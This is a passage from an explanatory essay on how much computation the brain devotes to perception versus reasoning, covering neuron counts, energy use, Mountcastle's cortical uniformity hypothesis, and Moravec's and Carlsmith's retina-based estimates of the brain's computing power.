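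Scans show that a region is active during a task, but not how much the task depends on it. Damage to the cerebellum disrupts balance and coordination far more obviously than it disrupts reasoning. Still, not all of the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons can be counted as serving movement, so their number doesn't establish that the brain is overwhelmingly devoted to movement.

### Where the energy goes

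The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses around a fifth of its power at rest, or about 20 watts. Divided equally among the brain's neurons, that is about 0.23 billionths of a watt each.

The brain's energy is not divided equally among its neurons. If every gram of brain used roughly the same amount, the cortex and its white matter would use 16 watts for 16 billion neurons, or 1 billionth of a watt each. The cerebellum would use 2 watts for 69 billion neurons, or 0.03 billionths of a watt each, about 30 times less. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because white matter uses less energy than grey matter and the cerebral hemispheres contain a lot of it. Even so, the cortex uses most of the brain's energy, although the cerebellum has four-fifths of the neurons. Most of the brain's energy goes on signalling, so energy use is arguably a better guide than neuron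 count to where the computation happens.

Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, cites a different pattern, in which the energy use of primate brains scales with the number of neurons rather than synapses. That may well be true across whole brains, which have a similar mix of regions, even if a granule cell and a large cortical neuron use different amounts of energy.

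Hard thinking adds little to the brain's energy use. The neurologist Marcus Raichle, who measured that use with scanners for decades, found that a task usually raises it by less than 5 percent of the resting level. Sharna Jamadar and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2025 and also estimated that effortful, goal-directed thought uses about 5 percent more energy than rest, or about 1 watt for a brain that uses 20 watts.

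The 5 percent is a net change in energy use, so it doesn't mean that a chess problem occupies only a twentieth of the brain. Some regions become less active during a task while others become more active, and circuits that were already running may switch to the problem without using more energy. The figure does show that the brain cannot shut down vision and balance and redirect their energy to reasoning, the way a computer can reassign its processors from one program to another. Most of the visual system keeps running even when a person does algebra with closed eyes.

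Association cortex also uses a relatively large amount of energy. Gabriel Castrillon and colleagues reported in 2023 that signalling pathways in the regions that expanded most in human evolution use up to 67 percent more energy than those in sensory and motor regions. They combined brain scans that measure each region's glucose uptake with scans that show how strongly its activity is tied to that of other regions. They attributed the extra energy use to neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how readily neurons respond. The finding is evidence against the idea that reasoning relies on a minor part of the brain that needs little energy. However, higher energy use does not prove that a region computes more, and the 67 percent figure is relative to a region's connections, not its neurons.

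| Quantity | Estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum, share of all neurons | 80% | Few brains counted; the cells are small and have few inputs |
| Cortex, share of all neurons | 19% | Estimates run from about 10 to 26 billion cells |
| Sensory and motor areas, share of cortical surface | 47% | Includes every area with a map, whatever else it does |
| Association cortex, share of cortical surface | 53% | Whatever the mapped areas leave over |
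| Visual cortex, share of cortical surface | About 25% (macaque: about 50%) | Where vision stops |
| Prefrontal share of cortex | 8–29% | The border, and whether one counts neurons or surface |
| Perception and movement, share of all neurons | 29–89% | The role of the cerebellum |
| Extra energy for a demanding task | About 5% | A net change that hides shifts between regions |
| Extra energy cost of association pathways | Up to 67% | Relative to connections, not neurons |

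### A billion bits in, ten bits out

Perception and thought can also be compared by how much information each handles. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the senses take in about 10^9 bits per second, while human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

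The larger figure comes from the eye. A cone, the type of cell that detects light in daytime vision, has a voltage that ranges over about 100 millivolts, with random noise of about 1 millivolt. It can therefore signal about 100 distinguishable levels. Its voltage follows changes in the light up to about 20 times a second. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, which uses the square of the ratio of signal to noise, gives

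20 × log2(100²) ≈ 270 bits per second

The 6 million cones in one eye can transmit a total of 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second, or about 270 bits per second each. The retina condenses this signal before it leaves the eye through the optic nerve. The nerve has a million fibres, each of which can fire about 50 spikes per second with about 2 bits per spike, for a total of 10^8 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister's main behavioural example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. The typist slows sharply when copying random letters.

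Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rates, because people are also slow at memorising information. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a record holder memorised one in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Champions have memorised a shuffled deck of cards at 18 bits per second and binary digits at 5 bits per second. The highest rates in Zheng and Meister's survey, for reading, speech and recognising objects at a glance, are between 28 and 50 bits per second.

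Zheng and Meister call the ratio of input to output, about 100 million, perhaps "the largest unexplained number in brain science". The ratio seems too large, because it compares the most information the cones could transmit with what a typist actually produces. Zheng and Meister also lower the typist's figure because English is predictable, but they don't lower the cones' figure for the predictability of the visual world, where neighbouring points usually look alike and one moment resembles the next.

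*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects much lower estimates of sensory input. One estimate is 10^7 bits per second for vision, 10^6 for touch, 10^5 each for hearing and smell, and 10^3 for taste, compared with a maximum of about 40 bits per second for conscious processing. On those figures, total sensory input is about 280,000 times the conscious maximum.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the figure for behaviour omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he called the argument for the figure "pretty airtight" when applied to conscious tasks and memories. Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in *Nature Neuroscience* the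 next year.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, makes a similar point about the cube. A solver chooses a few turns per second, and only those choices count towards the 10 bits. Each turn also requires the solver to position the fingers, steady the grip and correct small errors by touch. Zheng and Meister deliberately leave out these adjustments because pressing a little harder with the thumb doesn't change which turn is made. This makes sense for measuring choices, but it is a poor measure of what the brain has to compute, since the solver would drop the cube without the adjustments.

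A hypothetical example shows roughly how much this might matter. If the brain set each of 600 muscles to one of ten levels ten times a second, it would send out about 20,000 bits per second. That is 2,000 times Zheng and Meister's figure, although it's an overestimate if muscles mostly work in groups. Using this output and the lower estimate of sensory input would cut the ratio from 100 million to about 560, though a large gap between input and conscious choice would remain.

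### What the other neurons are for

Zheng and Meister divide the brain into an "outer" part, which handles the large volume of signals from the senses and to the muscles, and an "inner" part, which works with the few bits that matter for the decision at hand. They find it easy to see why the outer brain needs so many neurons. The primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, has about a billion neurons, arranged in about 10,000 modules of about 100,000 each. The modules all work at the same time, each analysing its own small patch of the scene.

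The prefrontal cortex also has about a billion neurons, and Zheng and Meister know of no good explanation for why it has so many. A realistic simulation of a simple decision circuit needed only 2,000 neurons. A fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000, so the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. Yet people consciously pursue one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although a player who could follow a thousand lines of play at once would have an enormous advantage.

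Zheng and Meister argue that neurons are not simply too noisy, since a single neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two visual stimuli as precisely as the whole monkey does. They also argue that the brain does not keep many spare copies of its neurons, since a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a permanent blind patch.

Zheng and Meister also doubt that the neurons are there to store memories. With 10^14 synapses at about 5 bits each, the brain could hold around 50 terabytes. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would collect less than 4 gigabytes. This argument depends on the assumption that people learn little from what they do not consciously notice. Zheng and Meister support it with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex adjusted to a narrower range of angles, a change that amounts to about 2 bits of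 information. But that is an unusually simple thing to learn, and learning to recognise a thousand faces, or how a wet floor feels underfoot, could take far more.

Zheng and Meister find task switching the most promising explanation. A driver looks from the road to the mirror to the speedometer, and each glance calls for different information and a different response. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister suggests that the brain may need such complex circuits to choose which 10 bits to extract and to change that choice every few hundred milliseconds. Experiments rarely test this because they usually have an animal repeat one simple task. Zheng and Meister also speculate that the prefrontal cortex might contain thousands of small modules for different tasks, much as the visual cortex has modules for different patches of the scene.

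A low output rate does not in itself show that the inner brain does little work, because bits of output measure how many alternatives a decision rules out, not how much computation it took. A chess computer that picks one of 32 legal moves delivers 5 bits, whether it examined ten positions or ten billion. The rate of input is more informative, because any system that uses a whole image has to process it. A vision program must handle millions of numbers, while a program that multiplies two ten-digit numbers starts with about 66 bits. Part of Moravec's paradox may come from this difference in problem size, and would exist even if evolution had refined vision and arithmetic equally.

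The one-at-a-time limit on conscious thought is better evidence for Moravec's argument. Association areas take up about half of the cortex and probably a large part of the cerebellum, so a shortage of neurons is unlikely to explain why people are slow at explicit reasoning. Many of those neurons may be processing memory, language or other people's intentions, and a person working through a proof cannot redirect them to the task. Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit, and that nobody really knows why.

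## Whether one cortical algorithm serves seeing and reasoning

Association cortex covers about half of the cortical surface, yet people reason slowly. Moravec's explanation, that selection has had less time to improve reasoning, holds only if reasoning and vision use different kinds of circuit. Under the hypothesis of cortical uniformity, however, all regions of the cortex have much the same circuitry and learn in much the same way, and the signals a region receives determine whether it handles sight, sound or planning.

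### Mountcastle's proposal

The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed this idea in 1978. In the 1950s, he had recorded from single neurons in the part of the cortex that deals with touch. When he moved an electrode straight down through the cortex, the neurons along its path all responded to the same kind of touch at the same place on the body. When he moved it parallel to the surface, it passed through blocks of similar neurons, with sudden changes between blocks. *Dynamic Neuronal Operations within the Somatic Sensory Cortex* (Mountcastle, 1988) gave the width of these blocks, or columns, as 200 to 500 micrometres. By then, researchers had found columns in sensory, motor and association areas of several mammals.

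Most of the cortex has six layers. Signals from the eyes, ears and skin reach it through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and arrive mainly in layer 4. Neurons in the upper layers send their output to other parts of the cortex, while many in the two lowest layers send theirs outside the cortex. Within a column of neurons, activity passes mostly up and down between the layers and spreads only a short way sideways. Mountcastle regarded the column as a module repeated across the cortex. Each module turns several inputs into several outputs in a way that depends on properties all modules share and on its own outside connections.

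On this view, regions differ mainly in where their inputs come from and where their outputs go. Mountcastle wrote in 1978 that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex", as quoted in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*. He added that the idea was unrelated to equipotentiality, Karl Lashley's older theory that one part of the cortex can do the work of another. Identical modules can still have fixed jobs if their connections never change.

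The word "algorithm" came after Mountcastle's proposal. Jeff Hawkins, who popularized the proposal in the 2004 book *On Intelligence*, wrote that Mountcastle had concluded that all cortical regions perform a common algorithm. Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle had claimed only a similar kind of processing. The claim of a common algorithm goes well beyond what anyone had measured. Ten years after the proposal, Mountcastle wrote that researchers could not say precisely what any small area of the cortex does, and that it was still an open question whether modules in different areas perform different operations.

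### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested the idea in newborn ferrets by redirecting signals from the eye to the primary auditory cortex, the part of the cortex that sound signals normally reach first. They removed the usual inputs to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the eye then grew into it, and its existing connections carried the visual signals to the auditory cortex.

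For *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur showed striped patterns to four of these animals and imaged activity in the auditory cortex. In a normal visual cortex, neurons that prefer stripes at the same angle lie together in patches, and patches for different angles meet at points called pinwheels. The rewired auditory cortex had both features. Its neurons were as selective for angle as those in a normal visual cortex, but the map was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in the normal visual cortex.

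The new input had also partly reshaped the sideways connections. A tracer injected at one spot marked about 12 patches of connected cells in the rewired auditory cortex, the same number as in visual cortex and three times as many as in normal auditory cortex. The patches were smaller than in normal auditory cortex but seemed larger than in visual cortex.

Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur reported in 2000 that the ferrets could use this rewired cortex to see. According to Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), the researchers rewired only one side of the brain, then trained the ferrets to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light that the normal side could detect. When the researchers then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets went the way they had learned for lights, which suggests they saw it rather than heard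 it. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped responding to such lights but still responded to sounds.

In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Makin and Krakauer accept that the rewired cortex guided the animals' behaviour, but object that detecting a light is a very general task that does not require the new map of angles. This understates the result somewhat, because the ferrets could also tell fine stripes from coarse ones, although less sharply than with normal vision.

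A more serious limitation is that the experiment compares two primary sensory areas. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, point out that such areas might well share a way of recognising patterns that the frontal cortex lacks. They also note that the eye's fibres grew to their new target partly by following chemical signals shared by visual and auditory areas. They knew of no published experiment that had successfully sent visual signals to the prefrontal cortex. Sur's group concluded only that primary sensory areas perform certain similar operations whatever the sense. The ferret experiment is good evidence that seeing and hearing can use the same kind of circuit, but it doesn't show whether reasoning does.

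### Visual cortex without sight

People who are blind from birth provide a better test of whether visual tissue can support abstract thought. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews brain-scanning studies in which these people's visual cortex responds to spoken language and mathematics. The response is stronger for meaningful words and grammatically complex sentences, and varies with the difficulty of a mathematical problem. Blind people with a stronger response do better on grammar tasks. Similar language tasks do not activate the visual cortex in sighted people.

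The case for a single cortical algorithm is much stronger if the same tissue can process vision in one person and grammar in another, but Makin and Krakauer doubt that this happens. They say a region has reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it does not perform in a typical brain, and thereby contributes to behaviour. In their view, the visual cortex of sighted people already receives weak signals from touch and hearing, and blindness only amplifies them.

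They also question the evidence that blind people depend on this activity. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the visual cortex doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille. But these pulses disrupted reading more than pulses over the hand area of the touch cortex did, which would be odd if the visual cortex were helping with touch. The effects of such pulses also spread to other regions. When surgeons remove dense cataracts that children were born with, the children, some as old as 12, can immediately see something and are even fooled by a classic illusion of perspective. That would be surprising if other functions had taken over their visual cortex.

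In many cases, a region seems to keep its function when its input changes. The area that responds to visual motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. Experiments on deaf cats show the same pattern. Three deaf cats were better than three hearing cats at locating lights far out to the side and at detecting motion. When researchers cooled a region of the auditory cortex that normally helps locate sounds, temporarily switching it off, the deaf cats lost their advantage at locating lights. In a separate experiment, cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect how well deaf cats located lights.

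When a stroke around the time of birth damages the left side of the brain, language too can develop in a predictable place, the matching areas on the right. Those areas already take part in language in most people, so Makin and Krakauer see no need to suppose that these areas have acquired a new function.

We would expect much the same findings if the cortex were uniform. They count against the idea that any region can do any job, but Mountcastle never proposed that. On his hypothesis, matching areas on the two sides of the brain should be the best substitutes for each other because they have similar connections. If a region's connections largely determine its job, and injury changes few of them, the region will keep its job even if its circuit could in principle do others.

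The responses to language and mathematics in the visual cortex of blind people are harder to explain as its original function applied to a new input. Xiao and colleagues consider the strict definition of reorganisation reasonable, but argue that amplified signals from other senses do not seem enough to explain responses that vary with a task's difficulty. They also report that activity in blind people's visual cortex is more strongly linked to activity in the networks for language and cognitive control. The responses to speech and mathematics are stronger or more specialised in people blind from birth than in people who lost their sight as adults, which suggests that these responses depend on early development. Yet the visual cortex keeps much of its original internal organisation, even in people born without eyes.

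The blindness studies are probably the best evidence that one kind of cortical tissue can serve both seeing and abstract thought. They do not prove it, because a region can be active during a task, and more active when the task is harder, without doing anything the task depends on. Xiao and colleagues do not consider it settled that the visual cortex performs new computations.

Reading is too recent a skill for any region of cortex to have evolved for it, so it shows what cortex can learn to do. As people learn to read, the visual word form area, a patch on the underside of the brain, starts to respond to written words. It also responded to Braille in sighted people who learned to read it by touch. Researchers have reported responses to Braille in blind people too, but they disagree about whether the area is processing the form of the words. But recognising letters is fairly close to recognising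 other shapes, so the area's success at reading does not mean that it would be equally good at long division.

### How much the regions differ

Neuron counts also bear on the hypothesis of uniformity. In 1980, A. J. Rockel and colleagues counted the neurons beneath equal patches of cortical surface in several areas and species. According to *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans*, the early counts were 80 to 120 neurons in a cylinder 30 micrometres wide, and the main exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, with 270. Carlo and Stevens (2013), in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, repeated the 1980 study with modern counting methods and confirmed its results.

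Other researchers found large differences in the number of neurons under each unit of cortical surface. In 2010, Christine Collins and colleagues flattened the cortex of several primates, cut it into pieces and counted the neurons in each piece. Cahalane, Charvet and Finlay (2012), in *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex*, reanalysed these counts and added measurements from four species of monkey. They found that the number of neurons under each square millimetre rises roughly fivefold from the front of the cortex to the back. Cortical thickness varies only about twofold, which may be why earlier researchers missed the trend. Ribeiro and colleagues also reject the assumption that the number of neurons per unit of surface is constant.

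Differences in where the studies sampled may explain some of the disagreement between the two sets of results, but probably not all of it. The number of neurons rises most steeply towards the back of the cortex, where the primary visual cortex lies, and that area was also the main exception in the early counts. A study that samples a few sites further forward could easily miss much of the trend.

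A fivefold difference in the number of neurons also need not mean a different algorithm. Cahalane and colleagues suggest that a single developmental process produces the trend. In macaques, some frontal regions stop producing neurons up to three weeks before regions at the back do, so they end up with fewer neurons, which have longer to grow branches. A front-to-back difference in timing is a simple rule that would take up very little of the genome.

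The neurons also differ between regions. Most of the signals that excite a pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex, arrive at tiny bumps on its branches called spines. Marcus and colleagues cite work by the anatomist Guy Elston in which pyramidal cells in the prefrontal cortex had up to 23 times as many spines as those in the primary visual areas. Studies of macaques and marmosets show that the branches become larger and more complex from one visual area to the next. A neuron with more spines can combine more signals, which would plausibly help a region that has to integrate information from many sources.

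This difference matters less for estimates of computing power than for theories of what each region does. Frontal regions have fewer neurons, but each neuron has more connections. Cahalane and colleagues cite evidence that adult visual, auditory and prefrontal cortex have roughly the same number of synapses per unit of volume. An estimate based on synapses would therefore give a cubic millimetre of each about the same computing power, provided that the synapses are equally active.

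Other differences look more like differences in circuit design:

| Feature | Sensory areas | Frontal or motor areas |
|---|---|---|
| Main local connections | Upwards, from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 | Downwards, from layer 2 to layer 5 (motor) |
| Connections that loop back among neighbouring neurons | Less common | More common (frontal) |
| Synapses under repeated use | Mostly weaken | Some strengthen (frontal) |
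| Most common type of inhibitory neuron | Cells containing parvalbumin, about 75% (primary visual) | Cells containing calretinin, about 45% (prefrontal) |

Marcus and colleagues collect these findings from many studies. Loops and synapses that strengthen could help a region keep a signal going after its source has gone, and frontal neurons do stay active longer than neurons in the primary sensory areas.

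Gene activity also varies across the cortex, but often gradually, with nearby regions having similar patterns. *Human visual cortex is organized along two genetically opposed hierarchical gradients* sorts visual areas by gene activity, and its main division separates early visual areas from later ones. Regions can therefore differ in gene activity even when they all deal with vision, so such differences between visual and frontal areas do not by themselves show that reasoning needs a different algorithm.

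In *Organizational Principles of the Primate Cerebral Cortex at the Single‐Cell Level*, Chen, Nie and colleagues (2025) analysed the positions and gene activity of more than 25 million neurons across the macaque cortex. Over three-quarters of the neurons lay in distinct clusters within their layers, and clusters of excitatory neurons were usually paired with clusters of inhibitory neurons. This fits the idea that the cortex repeats a local arrangement, but the cells' positions do not show what the clusters compute.

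Mountcastle's hypothesis requires separating a region's circuit from its connections, which is also hard. *A Predictive Structural Model of the Primate Connectome* finds that in macaques, the local structure of a cortical area is closely related to which other areas it connects with, how many connections it has and which layers they use. If two regions differ in both circuit and connections, comparing them cannot show which difference explains their different functions. The ferret experiments are valuable here because they changed a region's input while leaving the region itself in place.

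### One operation or many

Marcus and colleagues propose that the cortex contains many different computational building blocks, much as a microprocessor has a set of basic instructions. Sensory areas might specialise in recognising patterns, motor areas in producing sequences, and prefrontal areas in holding information and controlling where it goes. They note that after forty years, researchers still had not agreed on what the supposed universal operation was.

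One of their examples is variable binding, or temporarily attaching a value to a placeholder. To use the rule "double x" when x is 7, a system has to attach 7 to x and be able to attach 12 a moment later. The same ability lets a person tell "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". It is central to algebra, and a circuit that only recognises familiar patterns might do it poorly.

Researchers have proposed several ways the brain could bind variables. In one, a pattern of activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex acts as an address for information held in another part, and the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex, control access to that information. In another, neurons that represent the placeholder fire in rhythm with those that represent its value. Experiments had not established which of these mechanisms the brain uses, and Marcus and colleagues present their whole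 list of building blocks as a preliminary guess. Their objection to the universal operation therefore also applies to their own proposal, because nobody has identified the set of building blocks.

The genome is too small to hold a full wiring list, which favours repeated circuits, but it has room for regional variations on those circuits. Its size therefore doesn't settle whether one cortical algorithm serves both seeing and reasoning. To use invented numbers, if the cortex had 200 regions and each had 10,000 bits of its own wiring instructions, the total would be 2 million bits, or one three-thousandth of the genome. Marcus and colleagues describe how neurons in different regions could carry different molecular tags that guide the final local connections within a layout that looks the same everywhere.

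An intermediate view fits the evidence best. Cortical regions seem to share a basic plan and probably many learning rules, but their cell types, connections and timing differ in ways that suit different work. No one yet knows how much these differences matter for reasoning.

### What this means for reasoning

If the cortex is uniform, people reason with the same highly refined tissue that they see with, and they are poor at arithmetic because the task does not suit the circuit. Vision combines a vast number of uncertain signals at once and tolerates a few errors. A circuit that is excellent at this can be very inefficient at long multiplication, which requires a series of exact steps and fails if one digit is wrong.

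If one cortical algorithm served both seeing and reasoning, the brain's efficiency relative to machines would still be low for arithmetic and higher for vision, so Moravec's observation would still hold. His explanation would need to change, because the brain's relative efficiency would depend on the kind of problem that shaped the shared circuit. Reasoning tasks that resemble perception, such as judging a chess position at a glance, should suit the brain better than tasks that depend on exact calculation.

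If the cortex is not uniform, the circuits for reasoning might be less refined than those for seeing, as Moravec's argument suggests, or selection might have improved them specially in the human line. Marcus and colleagues cite a marked increase in the complexity of gene activity in the human frontal lobe, which they say one would expect if a new kind of computation had recently evolved there. This is weak evidence, because gene activity can change for many reasons and is not a measure of how well a circuit works.

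Many of the known differences are also much older than abstract thought. The increase in branches and spines from one visual area to the next appears in macaques and marmosets, and the front-to-back trend in neurons appears in all seven primate species that Cahalane and colleagues examined. The simplest explanation is that humans and monkeys inherited these differences from a common ancestor. So even if reasoning relies on specialised frontal circuits, selection has probably been shaping much of their design for tens of millions of years, though for functions other than reasoning.

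### The comparison with general-purpose networks

Artificial neural networks offer a parallel to Mountcastle's proposal, in which the basic module stays the same while the inputs and outputs change. One design, the transformer, now handles text, images and robot actions. A program first turns the input into a series of lists of numbers, each representing an item such as a word fragment, a small square of a picture or the positions of a robot's joints. In each layer, the network combines information from different items, giving more weight to some than to others, and then applies the same small set of calculations to every item. Training adjusts the network's parameters to improve its outputs.

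In 2014, Marcus and colleagues saw little evidence that a uniform architecture could capture language and abstract thinking. Transformers have since learned to do both with a uniform design. This weakens one argument against a uniform cortex, which could presumably support reasoning as well.

This does not show that the cortex is uniform. Engineers have also built good vision systems from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, so more than one design can work. Transformers with the same design can also learn different things. One trained only on photographs cannot write an essay, and a region of visual cortex may similarly be unable to do a frontal region's job, even if both started out alike.

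A single design can also be more efficient at some tasks than at others. A transformer performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text, it produces, so a model with 10 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^10 operations per token. Long multiplication of two ten-digit numbers takes about 200 single-digit steps. Even if the model could write the whole answer as one token, it would use about 100 million times as many operations. More training would not close that gap, because the model uses all of its active parameters however simple the problem is.

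## What it takes a machine to see

Seeing has no known procedure whose steps can be counted, as long multiplication does, so researchers estimate how much computation it takes from programs that do some of the work of the eye or the visual cortex. Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and robots already had programs that did similar work.

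### The retina calculation

A human retina has about 100 million neurons, but its output leaves through only about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to one small patch of the image. It signals a difference in brightness, either between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion). Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, counts this as a million detections per image, at ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes

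10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. Ten images per second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. They can still notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, and using that rate would multiply the total by five.

A machine with this much computing power can do much less with vision than a person can. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) lists what thirty years of robot vision had achieved at each speed. A program running at 10^6 instructions per second could track a white line, and one running at 10^8 could follow a road. A speed of 10^9 would be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space, and finding objects in clutter would take 10^10. Programs had already found objects in clutter on machines a thousand times slower, but they took about an hour.

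The calculation also leaves out several functions of the retina that Carlsmith lists. The retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to changes in light level, and helps to suppress vision while the eyes jump between points. Replacing a retina therefore probably takes more computation than the 10^9 estimate, though nobody knows how much more.

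### From the retina to the whole brain

The next step uses the functional method, which estimates the whole brain's computing power from a program that matches one part of it. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count gives 10^12 instructions per second, or 10^13 if the brain had 10^12 neurons, as some older estimates allowed. Moravec measured the brain's volume as about 100,000 times the retina's, so scaling by volume gives 10^14.

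Moravec's total was 10^13 in *Mind Children* (1988) and 10^14 in 1998, when he based it on volume alone. He preferred volume because neurons differ in size. *Mind Children* had already noted that the retina's neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average. Two small neurons use about as much energy and material as one neuron twice as large, so Moravec expected selection to maximize computation per cubic millimetre rather than per cell. One neuron with 10,000 synapses might compute as much as 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

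That argument seems reasonable, but the volume of the retina is uncertain too. Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith cites, gives an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, or 0.4 cubic centimetres. With Sarpeshkar's measurements, a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and the total falls to 4 × 10^12, so it hardly matters whether one scales by neurons or by volume.

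### Sandberg's objection

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, challenged the scaling in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange in which Robin Hanson and others also took part. Sandberg called the retina "a highly optimized and fairly stereotypal neural structure", which could make it a misleading sample of the brain. He also pointed out that the retina has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might have much more computing power. He thought volumes could not be compared between such different tissues and preferred to count neurons. (Sandberg wrote that Moravec's total might therefore be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but a smaller ratio between brain and retina makes it too large.)

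Moravec agreed that the retina was atypical and said he would have used another structure if he had had convincing programs to compare it with. Because vision is so important, and because light has to pass through the retina to reach its light-sensitive cells, natural selection may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. He conceded that his figure for the brain would then be too high. But the rest of the brain does not have to be thin and transparent, so natural selection may have found better designs there, which would make his figure too low.

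Moravec's own explanation of the paradox favours the first possibility. If selection refined seeing more than reasoning, a cubic millimetre of retina should take more computing power to match than a cubic millimetre of association cortex. Scaling by volume assumes that both take the same amount. Estimating each region separately and adding the results would correct for the difference, but in 1998 no program could convincingly match the work of any region other than the retina.

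Sandberg also estimated the brain's total computation without relying on the retina. He assumed 10^8 cortical columns, each connected to about 1 percent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. With each link carrying 100 spikes per second and each spike counted as one instruction, the cortex would need 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec rejected this method because he cared about useful computation, and the same number of spikes can produce very different amounts of it depending on how the tissue is built.

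### A yardstick made from vision

Moravec's figure cannot be used to test whether the brain sees efficiently. The retina has 1/100,000 of the brain's volume, so its share of 10^14 is 10^9 instructions per second. Dividing the running cost of the matching program by that share gives

10^9 / (10^14 / 10^5) = 1

The answer is 1 because the calculation started from the retina. If a programmer reduced the number of instructions needed for a detection from 100 to 10, the estimate of the brain's compute would fall to 10^13 and the answer would still be 1. In any functional estimate, the part of the brain used as the baseline comes out as exactly average.

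The figure can still show how other tasks compare with vision, but judging vision itself requires an estimate of B from another source. Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s rests mainly on counts of synapses and spikes. The retina's share of that by volume is 10^10 FLOP/s, which gives a value of 0.1. Across Carlsmith's range, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the value falls from 10 to 0.001, so the retina could be anywhere from ten times as productive as its size suggests to a thousandth as productive.

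### Neural networks that predict retinal cells

Later researchers built neural networks that predict when individual ganglion cells fire, and these require far more computation than Moravec's edge detectors. Carlsmith works out what two of these networks would imply.

In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the responses of salamander ganglion cells to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, and the cells' own reliability limits the correlation to about 0.8. Predicting one cell's response for one second takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP, but most of that computation is in early layers that many cells can share. When 2,500 cells share them, the computation per cell falls to about 10^7 FLOP/s, so a million cells need about 10^13 FLOP/s.

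The second network, which Eleanor Batty and colleagues published in 2017, captured about 80 percent of the explainable variation in the firing of primate cells. It uses about 10^5 FLOP for each 0.83-millisecond step, or about 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith is unsure how much of the network several cells could share, and assumes that each cell needs its own copy. The resulting estimate for the whole retina is 10^14 FLOP/s.

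| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the salamander network's 10^13 | From the primate network's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3–10^4 | 10^12–10^13 | 10^16–10^17 | 10^17–10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Volume or mass | 4 × 10^3–10^5 | 4 × 10^12–10^14 | 4 × 10^16–10^18 | 4 × 10^17–10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5–10^6 | 10^14–10^15 | 10^18–10^19 | 10^19–10^20 |

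The two networks thus imply between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, mostly above the range Carlsmith finds most plausible. He treats them as weak evidence, and there is good reason to agree, because predicting every spike seems to take much more computation than extracting the information the spikes carry. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50 pixels. With about half that, a network can identify what is in ten colour photographs per second, each with 20 times as many pixels, and it presumably detects edges along the way.

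The estimates could also be too low, because the rest of the brain changes more with experience than the retina does, and its neurons have more connections, including more that loop back. Still, several retina specialists told Carlsmith that scaling up from the retina was fairly reasonable.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

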